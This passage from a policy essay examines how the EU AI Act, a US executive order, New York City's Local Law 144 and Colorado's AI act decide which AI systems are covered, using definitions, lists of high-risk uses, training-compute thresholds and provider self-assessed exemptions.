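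The bank's formula looks like AI under the guidelines, because the Commission includes supervised learning and gives fraud detection trained on labelled transactions as an example. But the Commission also excludes systems used to approximate or speed up "traditional, well established optimisation methods, such as linear or logistic regression methods". If the regressions are examples of the excluded systems, the formula is probably exempt. If they are examples of the traditional methods that those systems approximate or speed up, this sentence does not exempt it. According to the legal blog post *The Commission's guidelines on AI systems* (Data Protection Report, 2025), the wording suggests that regression could be out of scope, which companies would welcome.

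The Commission excludes these systems on the grounds that they do no more than "basic data processing", and it suggests that many years of established use may be a sign of this. That comes close to making McCarthy's complaint a legal test. The age of a method is also a poor proxy for risk, because a lender using a familiar formula can still wrongly refuse someone a loan.

Suppose doctors write 300 rules linking symptoms to illnesses, and a program applies them to each patient. The Commission describes early expert systems for medical diagnosis as a prominent example of AI, but later in the same document it mentions "certain non-AI medical device expert systems" that use predefined rules. It doesn't explain the difference.

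It also excludes a chess program that looks ahead through possible moves and scores the positions with a formula its programmers wrote, because the program does not need to learn from data. The medical tool doesn't learn from data either. Perhaps the best available distinction is whether the program combines rules to reach conclusions that nobody wrote down. Under that test, a tool that displays one fixed message for each symptom is clearly exempt, while one that combines dozens of rules to reach a diagnosis is probably covered.

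A program that predicts tomorrow's temperature by averaging last week's is exempt. The Commission concedes that such systems may technically rely on machine learning but excludes them "due to [their] performance", a test that does not appear in Article 3(1). The ice cream shop's program is also exempt if it only predicts average sales, but software that had learned how sales vary with weather and holidays would probably be covered. The Commission also exempts machine learning that approximates the behaviour of clouds to speed up a conventional weather forecast, so using a sophisticated technique does not by itself make a system covered.

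According to Data Protection Report, the examples have no obvious logic behind them and the guidelines magnify the contradictions in the recital. The Irish Council for Civil Liberties reached a similar conclusion in *AI system definition guidelines fail to provide clarity* (ICCL, 2025).

The guidelines handle everyday software better, clearly exempting ordinary spreadsheets, database searches and sales charts. This removes much of the 2021 definition's over-inclusion. The Commission adds that the act imposes no duties on most systems that do count as AI. Doubt about whether a simple tool counts therefore matters mainly when the tool does a sensitive job, as at the bank. A programmer could have checked a system against the 2021 list in a few minutes. By Schuett's criteria, the EU gave up some of that precision for a definition that is less over-inclusive and more flexible.

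### The list of high-risk uses

In 2021, the Commission also proposed tying the heavy duties to how AI is used. Annex III of the proposal listed high-risk uses in eight areas: biometric identification, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services such as credit and welfare benefits, law enforcement, migration, and the courts. AI in products that already needed safety checks, such as medical devices, formed a separate high-risk group.

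Whether a system was on the list depended on its intended purpose, meaning the use its provider specified in the instructions, sales materials and technical documents. The provider is the company that develops a system, or has it developed, and sells it or puts it into service under its own name. Because employment was on the list, a company selling software to rank job applicants would have to manage risks, keep documentation and allow for human oversight, but it would have none of these duties for similar software that ranked songs.

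Listing risky uses looked very easy to administer. A provider knows what it is selling before the first sale, so it can find out its duties early and cheaply. An inspector can compare the product's advertising with the list without measuring the system's abilities. The list also suited the risks that most worried the Commission, such as discrimination in hiring, because those risks arise from a particular use.

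The list's first weakness was that governments could bargain over every entry. The Slovenian draft added digital infrastructure and environmental protection but removed software that police use to find patterns in crime data. In *How the EU Council is rewriting the AI Act*, Brussels Privacy Hub warned that removing the safeguards on this software could lead to false correlations and unnecessary arrests. Later negotiations produced an exemption, Article 6(3), for some systems whose uses are on the list.

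Nobody yet knows how well the list works in practice. The duties for listed systems were due to apply from August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to December 2027 because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. It can be easy to tell which systems are covered even when the duties are hard to apply. The regulation left the definition of an AI system unchanged.

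### Models with no stated purpose

The more serious weakness was that the list classified systems by purpose, and some systems have no particular purpose. In 2020, OpenAI had introduced GPT-3, a model that could write, translate and answer questions. The Commission's proposal had no separate rules for such models. A developer that offered one for any lawful use had no high-risk duties, however capable the model was, because it had not stated a purpose on the list.

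The Slovenian draft of November 2021 explicitly stated that general-purpose systems "should not be considered as having an intended purpose", according to Open Future's *Slovenian presidency proposal to exclude GPAI from scope* (2021). Selling one would therefore "not, as such, trigger any of the requirements or obligations" of the act. A company that gave such a system a purpose, such as ranking job applicants, would become the provider and take on any duties that followed.

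A sensible argument for this was that the company building the hiring tool knows who will use it and for what, while the model's developer may not. But the company may know little about how the developer trained the model and may be unable to correct a flaw in it. If fifty companies build on the same model, each has to look for that flaw separately. Some dangerous uses also never involve a product with a stated purpose, as when someone asks a general chatbot for help writing malicious code.

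A law can cover AI systems based on what they will foreseeably do, rather than on their stated purpose. The EU did this in 2026 when it banned AI systems that make realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. A provider breaks the ban if it intends its system to make such images, or if the system's design makes them a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible result and the provider lacks adequate safeguards. A company therefore cannot escape the ban by advertising its system as a general image generator. But officials have to judge what was foreseeable and which safeguards were adequate, so the ban has the drawbacks of a legal standard.

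The Council began to change course on general-purpose systems well before most people had heard of them. France took over the chair in January 2022 and proposed requirements for these systems, which governments discussed on 17 May, according to Agence Europe's *Artificial intelligence, French EU Council Presidency defines requirements for general purpose systems*. The position the Council adopted that December left the Commission to adapt the obligations for such systems in later legislation. Agence Europe's *Artificial intelligence, EU Council adopts its position for future interinstitutional negotiations* notes that earlier drafts under the Czech chair had included this arrangement. The position still relied partly on stated purposes, since a provider could avoid the duties by ruling out all high-risk uses in its instructions, provided it did so in good faith.

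OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, six days before the Council adopted its position. Governments had already started to regulate general-purpose systems by then, so ChatGPT could not have been the reason they started. Its influence is easier to see in the European Parliament, which was still working out its position. Millions of people were soon using one product for homework, programming and office work, which made it harder to defend a law that depended on each system having a particular purpose.

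In June 2023 the Parliament voted to put duties on the developers of foundation models, regardless of what customers built with the models. Developers would have had to identify and reduce foreseeable risks, and those whose models generated text or images would also have had to publish a summary of the copyrighted material used in training. The timing suggests that ChatGPT strengthened a change already under way, though nobody can say how far the Parliament would have gone without it.

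Negotiators for the two institutions reached a deal in December 2023. They kept the list of uses and added separate rules for general-purpose AI models, with extra duties for models that pose systemic risk. The act presumes that a model poses such risk if its training used more than 10^25 operations, a threshold a developer could check without knowing how its model would be used.

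## 2023: training compute becomes the line for the most capable models

A developer can check whether a model crosses the EU's threshold with one multiplication. For most language models, training compute is roughly:

6 × number of parameters × number of training tokens

Parameters are the internal numbers that training adjusts, and tokens are the words or parts of words in the training data. Processing a token takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition, and working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more.

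In July 2024, Meta released Llama 3.1 405B, a model with 405 billion parameters trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens. Its training compute was therefore about 6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13), or 3.8 × 10^25 operations. That is almost four times the EU's threshold of 10^25 but 38% of the American threshold of 10^26. A model of this size reaches the EU threshold after 4.1 trillion tokens and the American threshold after 41 trillion.

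Some models use only a fraction of their parameters for each token, and the formula should count only that fraction. A model with a trillion parameters that uses 50 billion at a time needs about as much compute per token as a model that uses all of its 50 billion parameters. A model's advertised size can therefore be a poor guide to whether its training compute exceeds a legal threshold.

Developers can also calculate training compute from their hardware by multiplying the number of chips by their top speed, the share of that speed they achieved and the time they ran. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark (2024), in *What does 10^25 versus 10^26 mean?*, used this method to estimate the cost of reaching the thresholds. He assumed that Nvidia's H100 chips ran at 40% of a top speed of 2,000 trillion operations a second and cost $2 an hour to rent. Reaching 10^26 operations would then take 34.7 million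 chip-hours and cost $69 million. Adding 50% for bugs and failed runs raised the estimate to about $104 million, compared with $10.4 million for 10^25.

Lawmakers also have to decide which computing counts toward the threshold. The EU act's explanatory text includes all computing meant to improve a model before release, such as fine-tuning and generating artificial training data. Heim and Koessler, in *Training Compute Thresholds*, would count only pre-training, the main run in which a model learns from its largest body of data. They found that fine-tuning usually added only about 1% to the total, and a duty to re-measure every adapted version would burden many more companies. But they cite estimates that later enhancements can improve a model as much as multiplying its training compute by 5 to 20 would. Developers have put far more computing into those later stages since 2024, which strengthens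 the case for the EU's broader count.

### From an example to an executive order

In May 2023, OpenAI and Microsoft both suggested using computing power to decide which models to regulate. Microsoft thought a compute threshold might be "the best option on offer today", according to *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* by Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues.

Two months later, *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) proposed a numerical threshold. Its 24 authors, Schuett among them, included academics and employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft. They wanted rules for foundation models that could turn out to have dangerous capabilities, such as helping a non-expert make a biological weapon. They did not think any existing model was that dangerous, and nobody could reliably predict which future model would be. They therefore looked for a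 test that could be applied before training began.

One option was to cover any foundation model trained with more than a certain amount of compute, "for example, 10^26 FLOP". They did not firmly recommend it and wrote that none of their options seemed fully satisfying. They felt more strongly that the law should clearly exempt models with no reasonable chance of being dangerous, so that small and academic developers would not have to worry. They estimated that training a model with 10^26 operations would cost nearly $100 million or more, so this threshold could also exempt those developers.

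Anderljung and colleagues foresaw two ways around such a line. First, models below it become more capable as algorithms improve. To address this, they suggested lowering the threshold by a formula tied to benchmark results, much as governments adjust payments for inflation. Second, someone could download a free model just below the line and train it further until it crossed. They therefore proposed minimal requirements for releasing models trained with a tenth or a hundredth of the threshold's compute.

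They also considered a test with no fixed number, which would cover only models likely to outperform the best model already shown to be safe. The line would move as regulators learned more. But if a new model used less compute and a better algorithm than the safe one, the regulator would need sensitive technical details to judge which was more capable.

President Biden's Executive Order 14110 used the same figure, 10^26, in October 2023. Its section on thresholds gives no reason for the number (Federal Register, 2023), so the paper plausibly influenced the choice, but this is unproven. *How do you know when AI is powerful enough to be dangerous?*, from ABC News, reported that the people behind such rules considered them an imperfect starting point for separating the best current systems from the next generation.

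Companies above the line had to tell the government about their training plans and how they protected the training process from attack. They also had to report who held the finished model's parameters, how they protected those parameters from theft, and the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to make a model cause harm. Companies only had to report this information; they did not need permission to train a model, and a bad test result did not stop them from releasing it.

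A lower threshold of 10^23 applied to models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA. The order does not explain that number either, but specialised biological tools generally need about 100 times less compute than general-purpose models, so a threshold of 10^26 would have missed them. Heim and Koessler were unsure that compute was the right measure for these tools. Data quality has much more influence on what they can do, and they are cheap enough that a low threshold might cover many laboratories.

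The order also required companies to report any computing cluster capable of 10^20 operations a second, if a fast enough network connected its machines. Running at its theoretical maximum, such a cluster would reach the model threshold of 10^26 operations in less than 12 days. The government could therefore have learned which companies were able to train a model above that threshold before any of them had.

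President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, the day he took office. Grok 3, the first model on the market trained with more than 10^26 operations, came out the following month. Companies may still have reported on models of that scale under the order, because its duties began when a company planned a training run.

### The case for counting operations

The main alternative to counting compute is to test what a model can do. But Belfield (2024) points out in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* that by the time a developer has the test results, a thief may have stolen the model or a user may have done harm with it.

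Heim and Koessler make the fullest case for compute. They argue that it is a single quantity that developers can calculate easily, whereas training data quality has many dimensions and capability benchmarks quickly become outdated. Developers can also calculate compute early enough to improve their security before training starts.

A third advantage is that outsiders can check the figure. A company that rents chips to a developer knows how many it supplied and for how long, and can calculate an upper limit on the compute without seeing the developer's data or code. Such checks are still mostly a possibility. Ansari (2026) found in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* that the EU, the United States and the United Kingdom all relied on figures that developers reported themselves. Billing records could already help, but they don't cover developers that own their data centres, and one supplier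 cannot see what a developer rents from another.

Heim and Koessler also argue that compute is hard to reduce without making the model worse. The evidence comes from scaling laws, which relate training compute to a model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts its data. In a well-known scaling law from 2020, loss is proportional to C^−0.05, where C is training compute, so cutting compute to a tenth raises the loss by about 12%. Belfield estimates that GPT-4 used 10,000 times as much compute as GPT-2, which is only four tenfold increases.

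But by the same formula, a developer that plans to use 5% more compute than the threshold can drop just below it and raise its model's loss by only about a quarter of 1%. The argument is therefore strong for a company trying to hide one of the world's largest models under a low threshold, but weak for a company whose model is close to the threshold anyway. Better algorithms allow larger reductions in compute. Heim and Koessler regard these as natural progress rather than circumvention, but a model that falls below the threshold this way is still exempt.

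Finally, a compute threshold spares small developers, because only companies that can afford a large training run can cross it. Belfield thought regulators could concentrate on 5 to 10 of the world's biggest companies. But the amount of computation a dollar buys had been doubling about every two years, so a fixed threshold reaches smaller companies over time unless lawmakers raise it.

Despite these advantages, Heim and Koessler call compute a "very crude proxy" for risk, which depends partly on who wants to misuse a model and how well society can defend itself. Like the California report, they want lawmakers to use compute only as a first filter. In their view, crossing the line should lead to reports, tests and perhaps some precautions, which a developer could drop if the tests showed they were unnecessary. The test results should then determine which lasting safeguards a model needs.

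Other laws already use thresholds this way, to decide what to examine more closely. American environmental officials first check whether the concentration of a contaminant exceeds a set level, and carry out a full risk assessment only if it does. The EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess the systemic risks they create. The number of users helps officials decide which platforms to examine, though it does not show that a platform is harmful. Critics of compute thresholds, whose objections dominated the debate in 2024, doubted that compute was good enough even for this initial screening.

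### The chip makers' way around a number

American officials had already seen companies design products around a numerical limit. In October 2022 the Commerce Department restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China, and Ansari notes that it used performance thresholds to decide which chips were covered. Under the main test, a chip needed a licence only if it exceeded a limit on calculating speed and could also exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more.

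Nvidia's A100 met both conditions. The company soon offered Chinese customers the A800, which calculated just as fast but exchanged data at only 400 gigabytes a second. In October 2023 the department dropped the condition on data exchange and added a test of performance relative to a chip's size, which brought the A800 under the restrictions. Nvidia then designed a slower chip, the H20, to fit below the new limits.

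The first version was easy to avoid because it covered only chips that met all of its conditions. Nvidia could give up some of the less valuable quality and keep all of the calculating speed. Developers don't have that choice under a threshold based only on training compute, because they can stay below it only by using less of the compute that improves their models. But the department took a year to close a gap that Nvidia had exploited within weeks, and AI developers release new models faster than chip makers release new chips.

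### How the EU combines a rule with a standard

Under Article 51 of the EU act, a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if it has "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The act presumes that a model meets this standard if its training used more than 10^25 operations.

That definition may explain why the EU's number is lower than the American one. Belfield estimates that GPT-4, probably the most capable model available when negotiators reached their deal in December 2023, took 2 × 10^25 operations to train. A threshold of 10^25 covered models like GPT-4, while 10^26 covered only models larger than any on the market. Heim and Koessler describe the lower threshold as regulating at the frontier and the higher one as regulating above it. The lower threshold gives officials information about models people already use, but it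 costs more to administer. Clark predicted that the EU would have to regulate many more companies than its lawmakers expected, because plenty of companies could spend $10 million on a training run. He guessed that the French company Mistral already had.

A provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of its model crossing the threshold, or of learning that it will. Under the presumption, Article 55 requires the provider to evaluate the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model from theft and attack. These duties add to those for all general-purpose models, which include documentation and a copyright policy.

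Under Article 52, the provider can argue in its notification that its model is an exception and poses no systemic risk. Suppose a company uses 2 × 10^25 operations to train a model that turns out to be worse than free models already available. The company could send the Commission its test results and ask for an exemption. If the Commission finds the argument too weak, the duties still apply.

The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of models with high-impact capabilities. Annex XIII lists what it must consider:

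- the number of parameters
- the quality or size of the training data
- the training compute
- the kinds of input and output the model handles
- its benchmark results, autonomy and access to tools
- its number of business users
- its number of registered individual users

The list sets no minimum for compute. A company could use 4 × 10^24 operations to distil a large model into a small one, and the Commission could still designate the small one if it performed as well as the leading models. A provider that disagrees can ask for a reassessment after six months.

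The 10^25 threshold therefore mainly determines who has to make the case. The provider of a model above it must show that the model is an exception, while the Commission must show that a model below it belongs with the most advanced. This matters in practice because the provider knows far more about the model. The Commission can demand documents and access for testing, but its officials must first suspect that a model below the threshold deserves their attention.

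The Commission can change the threshold through a delegated act, a kind of secondary legislation that takes effect unless the European Parliament or the Council objects. Article 51 requires it to do so when technical developments make a change necessary. Heim and Koessler infer from the phrase "most advanced" that the threshold should change as the leading models advance. The AI Act contains no formula for changing it, but Ansari cites a recommendation to raise it to 10^26 and review it periodically. Raising it to that level would end the presumption for Llama 3.1 405B and leave the Commission to decide whether to designate it.

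### A lower mark for general-purpose models

The act defines general-purpose models by the range of tasks they can perform, but gives no number. The Commission added one in July 2025 in its *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025). According to SCL's *European Commission issues guidance for general-purpose AI models under the AI Act* (2025), the Commission treats a model as general-purpose if its training used more than 10^23 operations and it can generate language, or turn text into images or video. At Clark's 2024 prices, that much training costs only about $100,000.

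This mark has less legal force than the threshold for systemic risk. The law firm Freshfields describes it as an indicative criterion in guidelines that are not binding, although the Commission will base its enforcement on them. A model can exceed the mark and still be too narrow to count as general-purpose. Another law firm, Quinn Emanuel, cites models trained only to play chess or transcribe speech, and expects disputes and lawsuits over which models are general enough.

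GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and was trained on about 300 billion tokens, so the compute formula gives roughly 3 × 10^23 training operations.

| Model | Training compute | Above 10^23 | Above 10^25 | Above 10^26 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (2019) | 2 × 10^21 | No | No | No |
| GPT-3 (2020) | 3 × 10^23 | Yes | No | No |
| GPT-4 (2023) | 2 × 10^25 | Yes | Yes | No |
| Llama 3.1 405B (2024) | 3.8 × 10^25 | Yes | Yes | No |
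| Grok 3 (2025) | More than 10^26 | Yes | Yes | Yes |

A model like GPT-3, which had no high-risk duties under the 2021 proposal, would now count as general-purpose. The guidelines also address who is responsible for the result when a company adapts someone else's model.

### How many models are over the EU line

No public count of notified or designated models appears to exist. The European Commission says only that its AI Office, which supervises these models, has received information from providers and discussed compliance with them since their duties began in August 2025. By July 2024, one model available in the EU had officially crossed 10^25 and researchers estimated that several others had, including GPT-4 and Google's Gemini Ultra, so the lack of a public count does not mean that few companies have notified the office.

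The AI Office gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026, as the Commission announced in *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). It can now fine a provider up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or order it to withdraw a model from the European market. Three weeks later, it sent its first formal requests for information. According to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, providers of models with systemic risk received additional questions about their duties under Article 55, so the AI Office evidently has a working view of which companies those are.

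*EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that more than 30 providers received requests. The requests covered general-purpose models of every size and went mainly to companies not already in informal talks with the AI Office, so the figure is not a count of companies above the line. The Commission would not say whether OpenAI or Anthropic received one.

The Commission's workload will grow if the threshold stays at 10^25 operations. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) forecast how much computing power would be available for AI and divided it among models of different sizes according to the pattern from 2017 to 2023. It projected 103 to 306 models above 10^25 by the end of 2028, and 45 to 148 above 10^26. The underlying database includes only notable models, so the true numbers could be higher. Under the current act, the provider of each model above 10^25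 that reaches the European market would have to notify the Commission, and officials would have to read any arguments the provider sent for an exemption.

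## 2023 to 2026: exemptions for narrow and minor uses

In 2023, while the EU's negotiators were adding rules for general-purpose models, they also looked for a way to remove trivial systems from the high-risk class. The high-risk uses listed in Annex III include analysing job applications, which, read literally, covers a program that only converts applications to PDF. Article 6(3) of the act therefore exempts a listed system if its task is minor enough, and lets the company that provides the system decide whether it qualifies.

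### The four conditions

The exemption is for listed systems that pose no significant risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, for instance because they do not materially influence a decision. Under the European Commission's *Article 6*, a system qualifies if its provider intends it to do any one of these things:

- perform a narrow procedural task
- improve the result of something a person has already finished
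- detect patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, without replacing or influencing a person's completed assessment unless someone properly reviews it
- prepare for an assessment that is on the list

The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) give examples of uses that do and do not qualify for these exemptions. Sorting school applications by the grade that pupils applied for is a narrow procedural task, but labelling documents "useful" or "less useful" is not, because choosing the label already involves judging the case. Software that flags contradictions in a finished report counts as improving completed work, whereas software that proposes a substantially different decision does not.

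The condition on patterns allows AI a larger role. A system can flag marks that depart from a teacher's usual pattern, and the school may then change them, but only after a person has reviewed the work. Under the condition on preparatory tasks, the system's work must come before the assessment and stay general. A tool may find the legal provisions that apply to a claim for benefits, but it may not recommend how to decide the claim.

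A provider that meets one of the conditions does not also have to show that its system is harmless, and the Commission accepts that some risk may remain. But the Commission wants the conditions read narrowly because they are exceptions to rules that protect fundamental rights. A provider cannot exempt a scoring tool just by requiring a person to approve each score.

A system that profiles people stays high-risk even if it meets one of the four conditions. EU data protection law defines profiling as automated processing of personal data to evaluate someone, for example their reliability, health or performance at work. Grouping people by age or height is not necessarily profiling, but using those facts to predict who will be a good employee is. The rule can also protect the people making decisions. A tool that looks for inconsistent hiring decisions stays high-risk if it evaluates the recruiters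 who made them, but it can be exempt if it studies only anonymised records.

### Sorting CVs and ranking them

Suppose an employer receives 500 CVs and is considering two tools. A converter sorts the CVs by file type and saves them all in one format. A ranker scores each CV out of 100 and shows recruiters the top 20.

Both tools are on the list, which covers AI for analysing and filtering job applications. The converter is exempt because changing file formats is preparatory and doesn't evaluate anyone. The ranker is not exempt because its scores influence who gets an interview, so it meets none of the conditions. Scoring people's suitability for a job is also profiling, which rules out the exemption too. The ranker stays high-risk even if recruiters are free to ignore the scores.

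Tools between these two are harder to classify. The European Commission exempts software that extracts information from CVs and organises it in a searchable database. It treats a tool as high-risk if it searches CV databases for criteria such as years of experience and produces a shortlist. Yet a recruiter who searches the exempt database for "five years' experience" also gets a shorter list of names. Recital 53, an explanatory passage reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*, even lists searching as a preparatory function.

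The difference may be whether the recruiter or the software selects candidates. A search that returns every CV containing a phrase leaves the selection to the recruiter, while one that works out which candidates fit has started to assess them. Many search tools fall somewhere in between because they list the most relevant results first.

Providers cannot avoid the rules by dividing a system that ranks job candidates into parts. If one module extracts candidates' skills, another compares them with the job advertisement and a third ranks the candidates, the Commission would classify all three as a single system. It applies the same principle to AI agents that reach a result through a series of linked actions.

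### Leaving the decision to the provider

A provider can claim an exemption without official approval. Before putting the system on the market, the provider writes an assessment that describes the system's purpose and explains why the system is on the list, which condition for exemption it meets, and why it does no profiling. The provider must show this assessment to the authorities if they ask, and must register the system in an EU database. Neither the provider nor its customers then have the duties that apply to high-risk systems.

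The converter illustrates the case for this arrangement. Without an exemption, its provider would need a risk management system, extensive technical documentation and human oversight for a program that changes file formats. Requiring advance approval would bring back some of that burden and delay harmless products. In June 2023 the European Parliament had voted for a compromise in which providers would notify an authority, which would have three months to object.

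More than 100 civil-society groups urged the negotiators that September to remove the exemption, arguing that it would let companies decide whether the law's main duties applied to them. The following month, Parliament's legal service criticised a draft of the exemption, warning that giving developers this discretion would create legal uncertainty and conflict with the act's aim of preventing harm. The final act still let developers assess for themselves whether they were exempt.

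The critics' concern about incentives is reasonable. Suppose, with invented figures, that the high-risk duties cost a provider €200,000 and the fine for wrongly claiming an exemption is €1 million. A provider that is caught pays the fine and must still comply, for a total of €1.2 million. A provider that cares only about money therefore gains from a false claim if the chance of being caught is below about 17%.

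National authorities can re-examine a system, order its provider to comply and fine the provider for misclassifying the system to avoid the rules. The deterrent depends on whether authorities know which systems to examine and can tell deliberate misclassification from an honest mistake.

### How often the answer is unclear

Honest mistakes could be common. In *AI Act* (2023), published while the act was still under negotiation, researchers at the German AI initiative appliedAI checked 106 AI systems that companies use in their business functions against the criteria in the Commission, Parliament and Council drafts.

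appliedAI classified 18% of the systems (about 19) as high-risk and 42% (about 45) as low-risk, and could not classify the other 40% (about 42). The high-risk share could therefore have been anywhere from 18% to 58%. The areas it found difficult included employment, critical infrastructure and law enforcement.

The study is dated because it did not consider the exemption in Article 6(3). The appliedAI Institute's *Risk Classification Database* acknowledges that the systems were mainly industrial and that the sample leaned towards Germany and the rest of the EU. The researchers had little information about some of the systems, which contributed to the unclear results. The 40% therefore reflects doubt about the products as well as the law, whereas a provider would know its own product. The new exemption should move some systems out of the high-risk class, but it also gives providers more terms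 to interpret.

The appliedAI Institute's later study, *Risky Business Safe Bets*, examined 628 German AI start-ups. It could not classify 69 of them (11%) and classified 142 of the other 559 as high-risk. Between 23% and 34% of all the start-ups were therefore high-risk, depending on the unclear cases. This range is much narrower than the earlier study's, but that study covered systems inside established companies, so the difference does not prove that the law had become clearer.

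### New York City's law on hiring tools

New York City has already tried letting companies judge whether a law covers their AI. Local Law 144, which the city began enforcing in July 2023, is the policy behind the "null compliance" that the California report warned about. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the law mainly requires an employer that uses a covered hiring tool to get a yearly bias audit from an independent auditor, publish a summary of the results and notify candidates.

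The auditor compares how often the tool selects people of different sexes, races and ethnicities. If it selects 50% of men and 30% of women, the impact ratio for women is 30 divided by 50, or 0.6. Under a common rule of thumb in American employment law, a ratio below 0.8 is a sign of possible discrimination.

The law covers a tool only if it substantially assists or replaces human discretion. Under the city's rules, that means the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or lets it overrule conclusions drawn from other factors. For example, the law covers software whose score gets 40% of the weight in an employer's decisions when an interview and work experience get 30% each. If the employer weights all three equally, the law no longer covers the software, even though the score can still decide many close cases and applicants cannot see the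 weights.

For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 student investigators checked 391 employers for the documents the law requires. They found bias audits from 18 employers (4.6%) and notices to candidates from 13 (3.3%). An employer with no published audit might use no hiring software, or might use software but leave its recruiters enough discretion to be exempt. It could also be using a covered tool and ignoring the law. The investigators could not distinguish these cases without access to the employers' software and decisions, and they called this situation null compliance.

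Employers' discretion may also have affected which audits they published. Nearly all the published audits reported impact ratios above 0.8. The tools may have treated groups that equally, but an employer that received a bad result could also have decided that the law did not cover its tool and published nothing. The published audits therefore cannot show how biased hiring software in the city is.

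Publishing the notices and audits did not help applicants much either. Consumer Reports' *New Research*, which summarises work by researchers from Cornell University, Data & Society and Consumer Reports, concludes that job seekers cannot be expected to find or use them.

The New York State Comptroller, the state's auditor, then reviewed the city's enforcement of the law from July 2023 to June 2025, according to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. The city's consumer agency had examined 32 companies and found one problem. AI Audits USA's *Local Law 144 statistics* reports that the Comptroller's team examined the same companies and found at least 17 instances of potential non-compliance.

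That gap suggests that the agency had not looked very hard, and it has since promised to enforce the law more actively. But the auditors had identified 17 potential violations and had not confirmed them. More inspections would help only if inspectors could find out how each employer uses its software.

Even the Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) cannot always give employers a simple answer. In slides for the audit industry, it advises employers to consult experts about whether the law covers their tools. It says a fully remote job at a company with offices both inside and outside the city requires a "fact specific analysis".

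### Keeping the register

The EU's register addresses part of New York's problem. A provider that claims an exemption must say so in a public database, so an authority can tell it apart from a company that has no listed system. Employers can also look up a tool before buying it. The register cannot show that the claim is correct, and a provider that ignores the law will not appear in it.

In November 2025 the Commission proposed abolishing this registration duty as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments meant to simplify EU technology law. Providers would still have had to write their assessments, but authorities would have needed another way to learn which ones to request. Both the Parliament and the Council restored the duty, according to *Digital omnibus on AI* (2026), and providers now have to enter less information. In the final regulation of July 2026, the European Union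 calls registration "crucial for effective market surveillance and public accountability". A short public entry seems a good compromise, since it takes little effort and the detailed reasoning is available on request.

The same regulation narrowed the other route into the high-risk class, which covers AI in products that already need safety checks. An AI system now counts as a safety component only if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to people or property. In a lift, software that stops the doors from closing on someone would still qualify, while software that only shortens waiting times would not. This change excludes some systems that the law didn't need to cover, but it also makes another part of the boundary depend on the provider's stated purpose.

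Nobody can yet count how many providers use the exemption, because the rules for listed systems do not apply until 2 December 2027. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), which its research service updated in October 2026, gives 2 August 2028 as the date for AI in regulated products. The rules were delayed because technical standards were late, and only one of those standards, on quality management, was out by October 2026.

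The classification guidelines are late too. The act required them by February 2026, but the Commission published only a draft, in May. EU AI Regulation Decoded's *Draft high-risk guidelines* (2026) reports that the final version is due by the end of 2026. The Commission does not appear to have adopted it by early December. The draft is not binding, so the examples a provider relies on could still change.

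### Colorado's list of exempt tools

Colorado's 2024 AI act covered systems that made, or were a substantial factor in making, important decisions about matters such as jobs, loans and housing. Like the EU, Colorado exempted narrow procedural tasks and tools that detect patterns in past decisions, but it also listed familiar technologies as exempt, including calculators, spreadsheets, spell-checkers, spam filters, databases and video games.

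A company that makes spell-checkers could find its product on that list without interpreting the word "procedural". But a listed technology lost its exemption if it became a substantial factor in an important decision. Ordinary spreadsheets were exempt, for example, but the exemption didn't cover AI in a spreadsheet that decided who got a loan. The list therefore reassured makers of everyday software without creating a large loophole, although hard cases still depended on the meaning of "substantial factor".

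The list of exempt technologies, which included calculators, also covered advanced chatbots and other software that answers consumers' questions in natural language, provided its terms of use banned discriminatory or harmful content. This made some sense for a law about unfair decisions, since a chatbot that explains how to apply for a mortgage does not decide who gets one. But the exemption did not depend on what else the chatbot could do.

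Legislators postponed the act's start from February to June 2026, and then replaced it with the statute on automated decision-making that Maldonado describes. Coverage under the new statute still depends on how a system is used. Because of these revisions, a company that classified its products under the 2024 act has to classify them again.

### Narrow tools built on powerful models

A company can now build the CV converter by giving a general-purpose model an instruction and access to the employer's files. The converter is still exempt, even if the model took 5 × 10^25 operations to train, which is above the EU's threshold for presumed systemic risk.

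The model's developer keeps its own duties whatever its customers build:

| Who | If the tool converts CVs | If the tool ranks CVs |
|---|---|---|
| Developer of the model | Duties for general-purpose models with systemic risk | The same |
| Provider of the tool | Write an assessment and register the tool | All the duties for providers of high-risk systems |
| Employer using the tool | No high-risk duties | Follow the instructions, oversee the tool and inform applicants |

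Before using a high-risk system, some employers, such as public bodies, must also assess how it could affect fundamental rights. Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that this duty also starts in December 2027. Data protection law applies to both tools.

This division of work makes some sense. A start-up that converts CVs cannot test whether the underlying model could help someone make a biological weapon, but the model's developer can. The ranker's provider knows more than the model's developer about how the scores affect applicants.

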